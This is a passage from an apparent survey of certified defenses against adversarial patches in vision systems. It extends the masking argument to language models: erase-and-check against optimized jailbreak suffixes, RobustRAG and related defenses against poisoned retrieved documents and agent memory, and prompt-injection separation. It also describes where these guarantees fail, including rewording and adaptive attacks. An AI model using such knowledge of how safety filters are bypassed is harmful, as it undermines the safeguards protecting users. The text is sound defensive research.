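Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defenses ineffective and proposed one that uses the matching scores to detect and suppress false depths. This seems sensible, because two nearly equal scores directly indicate an ambiguous match. The detector would also be useful without an attacker, since a striped fence can cause the same error. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) suggests, but does not test, using LiDAR, which could provide an independent distance measurement. For a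 flat pattern, LiDAR is a much better check than another camera.

### What a proof would need

Suppose a system has N observations of an object, from different frames, views or sensors. An attacker can control at most k of them, and the model labels the object correctly in the rest. If k is less than N, at least one label is correct, so an alarm that sounds at any disagreement will sound whenever a label is wrong. If k is less than N/2, a majority vote returns the correct label.

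This is almost the same argument as for masking, except that a covering mask set creates a copy without the patch, whereas a camera may never record a view without it. A sticker that stays in sight appears in every frame, so k equals N however long the video is. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a detector using successive frames and overlapping cameras, but the overlapping cameras don't help either if the sticker is in the part of the scene they share.

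A defender might settle for a probability instead, but the results from different frames are unlikely to be independent, because the frames show the same sticker to the same model. A pattern that works at one distance and angle is likely to work at the next, especially if the attacker optimized it for both. If a patch had a 90% chance of fooling the model in each frame, it would succeed in all of ten independent frames only 35% of the time, but with dependent frames that probability could stay close to 90%. The altered traffic cone, which both sensors missed in every frame, is an extreme example of this dependence.

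Physics can sometimes justify a value of k. A flat sticker leaves LiDAR's measurements nearly unchanged, so for that attack the defender can assume that the attacker controls only the camera. This assumption fails if the attacker can choose an object's shape. A sticker on one side of a box can't affect a view from the other side, but this helps only if the defender can get that view and the model can recognize the box from it.

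Another option is to allow a patch in every frame but limit its size in each. CertVLA, the certified defense for robots, does this, so it does not need to assume that frames are independent. The limit is hard to maintain for a moving car because halving the distance to a sticker quadruples the area it covers in the image. A sticker that fills 2% of the frame at 20 meters fills about 8% at 10 meters and 32% at 5 meters. The defender could rely on the earlier frames, but the sign that carries the sticker is also smaller in those and harder to read.

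## Attacks that exceed the assumed patch bound

Certificates based on masking hold only if the attacker changes one region no larger than the assumed bound and no other pixels. If the attacker uses a larger sticker, adds a second one or shines a lamp at the scene, the defense may still work, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

### Size and distance

A flat sticker of width S that faces a camera at distance Z appears about

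p = f S / Z

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-centimeter sticker is 30 pixels wide at 10 meters and 60 pixels wide at 5 meters.

Suppose a classifier receives a 224-pixel square cut from this camera's image without rescaling, and the defender uses the 36 masks from the earlier example, which cover every patch up to 32 pixels wide. The certificates stop applying once the car is closer than about 9.4 meters. The masks are 64 pixels wide, so they still hide some larger patches completely. At least one mask hides a 40-pixel patch at 66% of its possible positions, but a 60-pixel patch at only 3%. An attacker who can choose the position can keep a patch as small as 33 pixels wide from being completely hidden by any mask.

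Most tests of certified defenses assume a patch covering about 2% of the image. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that starts with a small patch and enlarges it when progress stalls. The attack uses only the object detector's output scores. It succeeds if the confidence in the most strongly detected class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less.

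| Object detector | Attack success | Median patch area |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% |

The published areas imply that the images were 416 pixels wide, so a patch covering 2% of an image would be 59 pixels wide. Against Faster R-CNN, the attack already succeeded on more than 70% of images when patches were 60 pixels wide, so a 2% bound would have covered most of the successful patches. Against YOLOv5, the attack succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time at 40 pixels and 45% to 50% at 80, so the bound would have covered perhaps half of the successful patches.

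The comparison is loose because the 2% bound comes mainly from image classification, where the patch has to change one label, not suppress a detected object. An attacker with access to gradients could probably also succeed with smaller patches. But the experiment shows that an attacker would respond to a size bound by trying a bigger patch when a small one fails.

### More than one patch

Two stickers can be too far apart for any single mask to hide both. To detect k patches, a defender must hide k regions at once. Xiang and colleagues show that for PatchCleanser to recover from k patches, the classifier must label the image correctly with up to 2k regions hidden. With 36 masks, detecting two patches requires testing 630 pairs of masks. Certifying recovery from two patches requires testing 58,905 sets of four, plus smaller sets for cases where masks coincide. Zhou and colleagues measured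 about 4 milliseconds per masked copy. At that speed, the pairs take about two and a half seconds and the sets of four about four minutes.

The defender needs the sets of four only when certifying test images, but PatchCleanser would still have to classify every input under all 630 pairs of masks. Using nine larger masks would reduce the numbers to 36 pairs and 126 sets of four, but each mask hides 18% of the image, so four can hide 73%.

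ViP, which Li and colleagues describe as the first certified detector for two patches, covers both patches with a single mask instead of a pair. It treats the image as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom, so the 14 tokens along each axis form a ring. Two patches on this ring start at most seven tokens apart, so a window seven tokens longer than one patch can hide both. The window has only 196 possible positions. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with the masked autoencoder.

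| Largest width of each patch | One patch | Two patches | Share of the image hidden for two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 pixels | 77.7% | 42.0% | 41% |
| 33 pixels | 74.6% | 33.3% | 51% |
| 49 pixels | 70.9% | 23.9% | 62% |
| 65 pixels | 67.2% | 14.1% | 73% |
| 81 pixels | 62.9% | 4.8% | 86% |

With two patches of up to 33 pixels, these figures imply a false alarm on about 60% of the images the model labels correctly.

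The low numbers come largely from the size of the windows. PatchCleanser's condition for correcting one patch also certifies detection of two. A detector that tried every pair of PatchCleanser's masks on Xiang and colleagues' vision transformer would therefore have a certified accuracy of about 62% against two 32-pixel patches, almost twice ViP's 33.3%. It would need 630 masked copies instead of 196, but each would hide at most 16% of the image. Training may also explain part of the difference. Xiang and colleagues trained their classifier on partly hidden images for the defense, while Li and colleagues relied on the masked autoencoder's pretraining and did no further training for detection.

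Handling pairs only postpones the problem, because an attacker can easily add a third sticker, which raises the number of combinations to 7,140. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can restrict how many patches a real attacker uses.

### Strips, light and lenses

A bound stated as a percentage of the image can also mislead, because whether a mask covers a patch depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. Each row of this table describes an attack that changes about 1% of a 224×224-pixel image.

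| What the attacker adds | Smallest upright square that contains it |
|---|---|
| One sticker, 22 × 22 pixels | 22 pixels wide |
| A strip, 5 × 100 pixels, placed upright | 100 pixels wide |
| The same strip at 45 degrees | About 74 pixels wide |
| Two stickers, 16 × 16 pixels, in opposite corners | 224 pixels wide |

Xiang and colleagues handle upright strips with the six rectangular mask shapes mentioned earlier. A rectangle that takes up at most 1% of the image has at most 501 pixels, so one that is 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide. One 12 × 83 shape therefore covers every rectangle in that height range, and five more shapes cover the other heights. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, guarding against all such rectangles instead of only squares raised HiCert's false alarm rate from 47.1% to 55.6% and lowered its certified accuracy by less than a percentage point.

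A guarantee for the six shapes doesn't cover the slanted strip. An upright strip on a sign can easily appear slanted when a camera views it from the side. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier digital tests for assuming that patches are square and aligned with the image.

Colored light can fit the patch model. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a flashlight, colored plastic and a cut-out template to project a triangle. The attacker chooses only nine numbers, which set the triangle's position, size, shape and color. In digital tests on four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the triangle cut accuracy from 93–98% to 11–36%. The triangle fits inside a circle with a radius of at most 20% of the image's shorter side. In a 224-pixel image,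 a 90-pixel patch bound would cover it, but the usual 32-pixel bound would not.

Other attacks use shadows. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) models them as a darkened polygon on the sign, and also tests simulated sunlight, headlights and reflections. A certificate covers any of these if the whole change fits inside the bounded square, since the proof holds for any content. The same condition applies to attacks people can't see, such as the infrared display that fools traffic-sign classifiers in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) and GhostStripe, described in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Unlike the simulated triangle, a real lamp also brightens its surroundings a little, so its light may extend outside the square.

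Film on the lens is outside the patch model. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) covered a lens with a mostly translucent sticker and made ImageNet classifiers return the target label 49.6% of the time. A dot on the lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a wide, faint blot in the picture. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) used a transparent film with eight printed shapes against object detectors, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that places a color film between the lens and the object. A mask large enough to hide such a film would hide most or all of the picture.

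An attacker can also damage the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes small scratches designed to turn headlights and reflections into streaks. In driving images, the streaks caused models that estimate distance from a single camera to place vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. One short streak might fit under a mask, but several lights can produce several streaks, and their positions change with the scene. The picture looks normal without a bright light, so the sensible defense is to inspect the lens itself.

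### Changes that spread before masking

Even a sticker within the bound can cause trouble if software processes the image before the defender masks it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write an object detector as

f = h ∘ g ∘ S

where S resizes, normalizes and pads the camera image, g extracts features, and h produces the boxes. The patch is already in the picture when S runs. If the defender masks the output of S, the masks must cover everything the patch changed in that output.

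Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels. A 5 × 5 blur spreads the patch's effect two pixels past each edge, so a 32 × 32 patch changes a 36 × 36 square. Resizing usually mixes neighboring pixels too, and can add a pixel or so on each side. JPEG compresses images in 8 × 8 blocks, and changing one pixel can alter its whole block. A 32 × 32 patch can touch five blocks across and five down, an area of 40 × 40 pixels. Many JPEG files store color at half resolution, which makes the color blocks 16 pixels wide and increases the affected area to at least 48 × 48.

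Some image-processing steps spread a patch's effect over the entire image. If software adjusts the contrast using the average brightness, a white patch slightly changes every other pixel. A camera's automatic exposure can do the same before any software receives the image.

These traces are usually faint, and an attacker would probably struggle to control a label with them alone. But the proof requires the masked copies of the clean and patched images to be identical, so it no longer applies if even one pixel differs by a single gray level. Masking first and then resizing or blurring each masked copy keeps the two copies identical, but the processing has to be repeated for every mask. Masking first can't undo automatic exposure or compression inside the camera, so the designer has to lock the exposure and add a margin to the bound for compression.

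### Justifying a bound

Researchers use the 2% bound largely because it makes results comparable, but anyone deploying a defense needs a reason to believe that a real attacker will stay within it.

For traffic signs, Hingun and colleagues measure patches in inches on the sign instead of pixels. This suits a classifier that receives each sign cropped and rescaled to 224 pixels, because the sticker then takes up the same share of the input at any distance. If the crop fits the sign exactly, a 32-pixel bound allows a sticker one-seventh as wide as the sign. US stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, so the limits are 3.4, 5.1 and 6.9 inches. A 5-inch sticker is within the bound on the 36-inch sign but spans 47 pixels on the 24-inch one, so the designer has to work from the smallest sign the system will have to classify. The designer also has to argue that somebody would notice and remove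 a larger sticker. That depends on road maintenance, so experiments on a classifier can't support it.

When a model receives the whole camera frame, distance to the sign matters again, but perhaps only up to the point where the car must brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed attacked stop signs from 45 meters down to 4 and fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator. None of five published attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour, although the most effective one hid the sign 71% of the time. The car always registered the sign before reaching its minimum braking distance, about 15 meters at 30 miles per hour.

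At 15 meters, the 30-centimeter sticker from the earlier example is only 20 pixels wide. A designer could require the car to make a certified decision by that distance and keep it as the sticker appears larger. But attackers can also design patches for braking distances. When Wang and colleagues optimized patches for the distances and sign sizes that matter to a moving car, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

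A designer who is unsure of the patch size can choose a generous bound, since a guarantee against a large patch also applies to smaller ones, as Xiang, Mittal and two colleagues note in *PatchGuard*. A larger bound lowers certified accuracy, but PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean images hardly changed when Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times its true area, and it stayed above 80% with a bound of a quarter of the image. With a bound of 192 × 192 pixels, however, clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing.

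A masking detector raises more false alarms when it assumes a larger patch bound. ViP's results for a single patch imply a false alarm rate of about 11% with a bound of 33 pixels, 20% with 65 pixels and 36% with 113 pixels.

*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) calls it unrealistic to expect a defender to know the patch size and proposes a defense that works without it. However, masking needs only an upper limit on patch size, and the proposed defense has one too, since it assumes the patch covers at most a quarter of the image. Adversarial clothing can exceed that limit when its wearer stands close to the camera.

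## Applying the masking argument to language models and other safeguards

The agreement theorem for masking detectors makes no use of the fact that the input is an image. It rests on three conditions:

1. The attacker controls only a bounded part of the input.
2. A manageable set of deletions, fixed in advance, includes one that removes all of that part.
3. The model still gives the right answer on what remains.

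In an image, 36 masks can cover every position a small patch could take, and a suitable model still recognizes most objects with a square missing. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the attacker might control a string at the end of a prompt or a document that a search engine returns.

### Erasing the end of a prompt

Developers often screen a language model's prompts with a safety filter, a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe. An attacker can get a harmful request past the filter by appending tokens optimized for that purpose. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check to stop this. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version,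 the procedure blocks the prompt.

For the proof, suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens. Erase-and-check tests a version of P + α with exactly the tokens in α removed. That version is P, so the filter flags it and the procedure blocks P + α.

This does not depend on the content of α. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, but the defender has to try only 20 lengths.

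Erasing exactly the appended tokens restores the complete request, whereas masking a patch can't recover the part of the scene it covered. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, however large d is. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% when they prompted Llama 2 to act as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. They tested DistilBERT on only 120 harmful prompts. Without the erasing step, optimized suffixes of 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past the DistilBERT filter.

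The procedure can reject safe prompts, because a prompt passes only if the filter also accepts every shortened version of it. For example, erasing the last four words of "Explain how to steal a base in baseball" leaves "Explain how to steal", which the filter might label harmful. With up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 as the filter and 98% using DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened safe prompts.

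That test was easy. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, and many were schoolbook questions. They averaged about 14 tokens, so erasing 20 would delete most of them entirely. A pasted contract or a long email has many more fragments that could look harmful.

### How the number of checks grows

The attacker may also insert tokens in the middle of the request. Erase-and-check can handle this by erasing every block of up to d tokens, or every combination of blocks, and the proof stays the same. The table gives the growth rates from Kumar and colleagues for a prompt of n tokens, and the number of versions to check when n is 100 and d is 20.

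| What the attacker may add | Checks grow like | Checks for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to d tokens at the end | d | 21 |
| One block of up to d tokens anywhere | nd | 1,811 |
| Two blocks of up to d tokens each | (nd)² | About 1.3 million |
| Up to d tokens scattered anywhere | nᵈ | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

With DistilBERT, guarding against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on the short test prompts. A 14-token prompt has about 6,500 versions with up to six tokens missing, but a 100-token prompt has about 1.3 billion, and checking them at the same speed would take more than a month.

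More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If the filter had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each shortened prompt, it would block about 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks and 84% after 1,811. Real errors are not independent because the shortened prompts resemble one another, but the Llama 2 filter did lose accuracy faster with inserted blocks than with suffixes.

Erasing larger blocks of text in larger steps would save time, as larger masks do for images, but it would also erase part of the request. Kumar and colleagues point out that part of a harmful prompt can be harmless, so the filter might have nothing left to flag.

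Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but it does not guarantee detection. Only one shortened prompt matches the original request exactly, and a random 30% will usually miss it. The high detection rate must therefore come mostly from suffixes that stop working when they lose a few tokens.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) uses this kind of fragility to certify SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt. The certificate assumes that changing at least k characters of the suffix disables the attack with a stated probability, so it does not cover suffixes that survive such changes more often than assumed. Erase-and-check does not depend on this assumption.

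Newer certificates also cover tokens that the attacker replaces. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) averages a safety detector's output over randomly altered copies of the prompt. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee held for an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in a harmful prompt, far fewer than an ordinary rewording changes. For one based on Llama 3, it held for an average of 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a region at the end.

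In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the structural part of the prompt fixed and randomly drop tokens from the rest. They also train the model to handle the missing tokens, as researchers did for masked images. On Llama 3, this kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts and cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, though the 1.2% covers only the attacks they ran.

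### Answers from isolated documents

Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents related to a question and a language model uses them to answer. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get a false or manipulative document into the fetched documents. If the model reads all the documents together, a single bad one can determine the whole answer.

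*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question separately from each retrieved document. If the attacker controls at most k′ of the k documents, at most k′ of the answers can be corrupt, whatever the documents contain. This resembles the vote among strips of an image. Xiang had earlier led the work on PatchCleanser.

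For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG returns the answer with the most votes. To certify a question, the defender removes the k′ lowest-ranked genuine documents, which the attacker's k′ documents would push out, and counts the votes from the rest. If the winner leads by more than k′ votes, the attacker cannot change the result. With ten documents and one corrupted, a count of 6 to 3 among the nine genuine ones is safe, but at 5 to 4 the attacker's vote could produce a tie.

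Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer the question using only those. Suppose a keyword must appear in three answers, and one of the ten documents is corrupt. "Everest" appears in six genuine answers, so it is kept. "Fuji" appears only in the corrupt one, so it is removed. "Nepal" appears in two genuine answers, so the attacker can decide whether it reaches three.

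The defender can therefore list every keyword set the attacker could produce, run the model on each, and guarantee that the attacker cannot cause an answer worse than the worst one found. If the attacker can affect more than 15 keywords, there are too many sets to try, and RobustRAG treats the question as uncertified.

The table shows results when one of ten documents is corrupted. The ranges cover two language models and, for short answers, two ways of combining the text.

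| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, RealtimeQA | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Each row is based on 100 questions, so the figures could easily be off by several points. Certified accuracy drops to zero when five of the ten documents are corrupt. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. This is much less than ten times as long because each run reads only one document.

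The model must also be able to answer from a single document. If one page names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither page alone is enough to answer where the film's director was born. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining documents, and they suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports a test of a defense modeled on RobustRAG against a newer attack that plants a single document. The defense lowered the attack's success rate, but only to between 20% and 43%. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only questions that have a certificate.

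### Follow-up defenses and their assumptions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to lose less information. The system also answers from each document separately, but a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, choosing higher-ranked documents when sets are equally large, and gives the whole set to the language model at once. This helps most with long answers. On a task of writing short biographies with a small Llama 3.2 model, the system scored 73 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 56 for RobustRAG, and still scored 71 when the top-ranked document was malicious.

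The guarantee is weaker, though, because it assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and that the model judging contradictions rarely errs, even on answers the attacker has influenced. With ten documents and one corrupted, the theorem requires that model to find a contradiction between two genuine answers less than about 5.6% of the time. The model Shen and colleagues used is wrong on about 9% of a standard test. That figure includes other kinds of error, so the condition may still hold, but nobody has shown that it does.

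*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) moves further back toward detection by appearance. Its filter measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model and removes the outliers. The proof assumes that fewer than half the documents are poisoned and that the changes they cause are already separated from those caused by genuine documents. These assumptions limit both how much the attacker controls and what the attack looks like. Even in the adaptive tests, the attacker had no access to the separate model, although a defender may well use a public one.

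*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) proves a limit on how far poisoned documents can shift the combined embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the retrieved text. With 20% of the documents poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. But the theorem doesn't establish how large a shift would change the answer.

*SMSR* (2026) applies the argument to the memory of an AI agent that stores an entry after each interaction and later retrieves similar ones. It assumes that the attacker controls a bounded number of the retrieved candidates. An attacker who can interact with the agent repeatedly can add many entries, so something must enforce the bound, such as a limit on how many entries from one user the agent may retrieve.

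### Requests with nothing to delete

An attacker can reword a harmful request from beginning to end instead of appending tokens to it. The prompt then has no separate adversarial part to erase. Erase-and-check guarantees only that added tokens cannot hide a request that the filter already flags, so the guarantee does not apply if the filter misses the new wording. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the harmful request itself as a problem for future work.

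The proof for images also assumes that adding a patch doesn't change the correct label. A banana with a sticker beside it is still a banana, but added words can change what a prompt asks for. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful request followed by an instruction to refuse and explain the danger. The complete prompt is arguably harmless, but erase-and-check must block it because the guarantee covers every suffix of up to d tokens, including those that make the request benign. A stronger certificate of this kind can therefore make the filter less accurate.

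People also disagree about which requests are harmful, and the answer may depend on facts outside the prompt. A nurse might routinely ask about the lethal dose of a medicine, but the same question is alarming if it comes from someone in despair. The certificate treats the filter's classification of the original request as correct, so it can't fix a wrong one.

When there is no separate part to delete, a defender can use a statistical bound instead. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds how often a language model acting as a safety judge misses an attack, provided that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A different mix of attacks can invalidate the bound, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Defenses tested only by experiment also have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini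 and colleagues bypassed 12 recent language-model defenses with adaptive attacks, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

### Building the bound into the system

One response is to design systems so that the part of the input an attacker controls is small and easy to identify. In an image, the defender has to guess how large a patch might be and try every position. But a program that assembles a prompt can record which tokens came from the developer, the user or a web page, keep them separate, and limit how much each source contributes.

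*Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes a system that converts raw documents into structured claims before any agent can act on them. The paper contrasts this with RobustRAG, where the model still reads each possibly poisoned document directly. In CaMeL, a policy layer outside the language model tracks where data came from and checks each action, such as sending an email, against that origin. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that this protects even a model whose internals the operator cannot inspect. But CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and the paper warns that features of that language prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

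Separation can also limit the content of an attack, which a patch bound never does. Suppose the component that reads a stranger's email may pass on only a date within the next year and a yes or no. There are 730 possible messages, few enough to test every one. The attacker can still choose a wrong date, but cannot send an instruction to delete files through this component.

Detection is harder because it requires recognizing the attack. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) observes that detectors need an extremely low false alarm rate to be useful, that many existing ones don't perform well enough, and that developers must keep retraining them as new attacks appear.

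The opposing view is that bounded guarantees draw attention away from what real attackers do. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certificates, and that the word "guaranteed" can create risk by raising users' expectations. Erase-and-check is open to this criticism. Kumar and colleagues extended their proof to cover scattered tokens, although they knew of no attack that used them, but the proof does not cover rewording, which anyone can do.

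The criticism is strongest when the user is the attacker. Someone typing into a chatbot controls the entire user prompt, so "at most 20 added tokens" describes one method of attack but doesn't stop the user from adding more. Better deletion schemes won't change that. When the attacker is a third party whose text enters through a document or an email, the system can actually limit how much text they add, and designing defenses around that limit seems clearly worthwhile.

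Even then, somebody has to enforce the limit. An attacker who owns three of the websites in the results can exceed RobustRAG's limit of one corrupted document in ten. Shen and colleagues rely on search engines' long experience of keeping manipulated pages out of the top ranks, which makes a small number of corrupted documents plausible for web search but not for a company wiki that every employee can edit. Tighter channels also prevent some useful work. An assistant that summarizes a stranger's email must pass on free text, so it can't be restricted to a list of 730 permitted messages.
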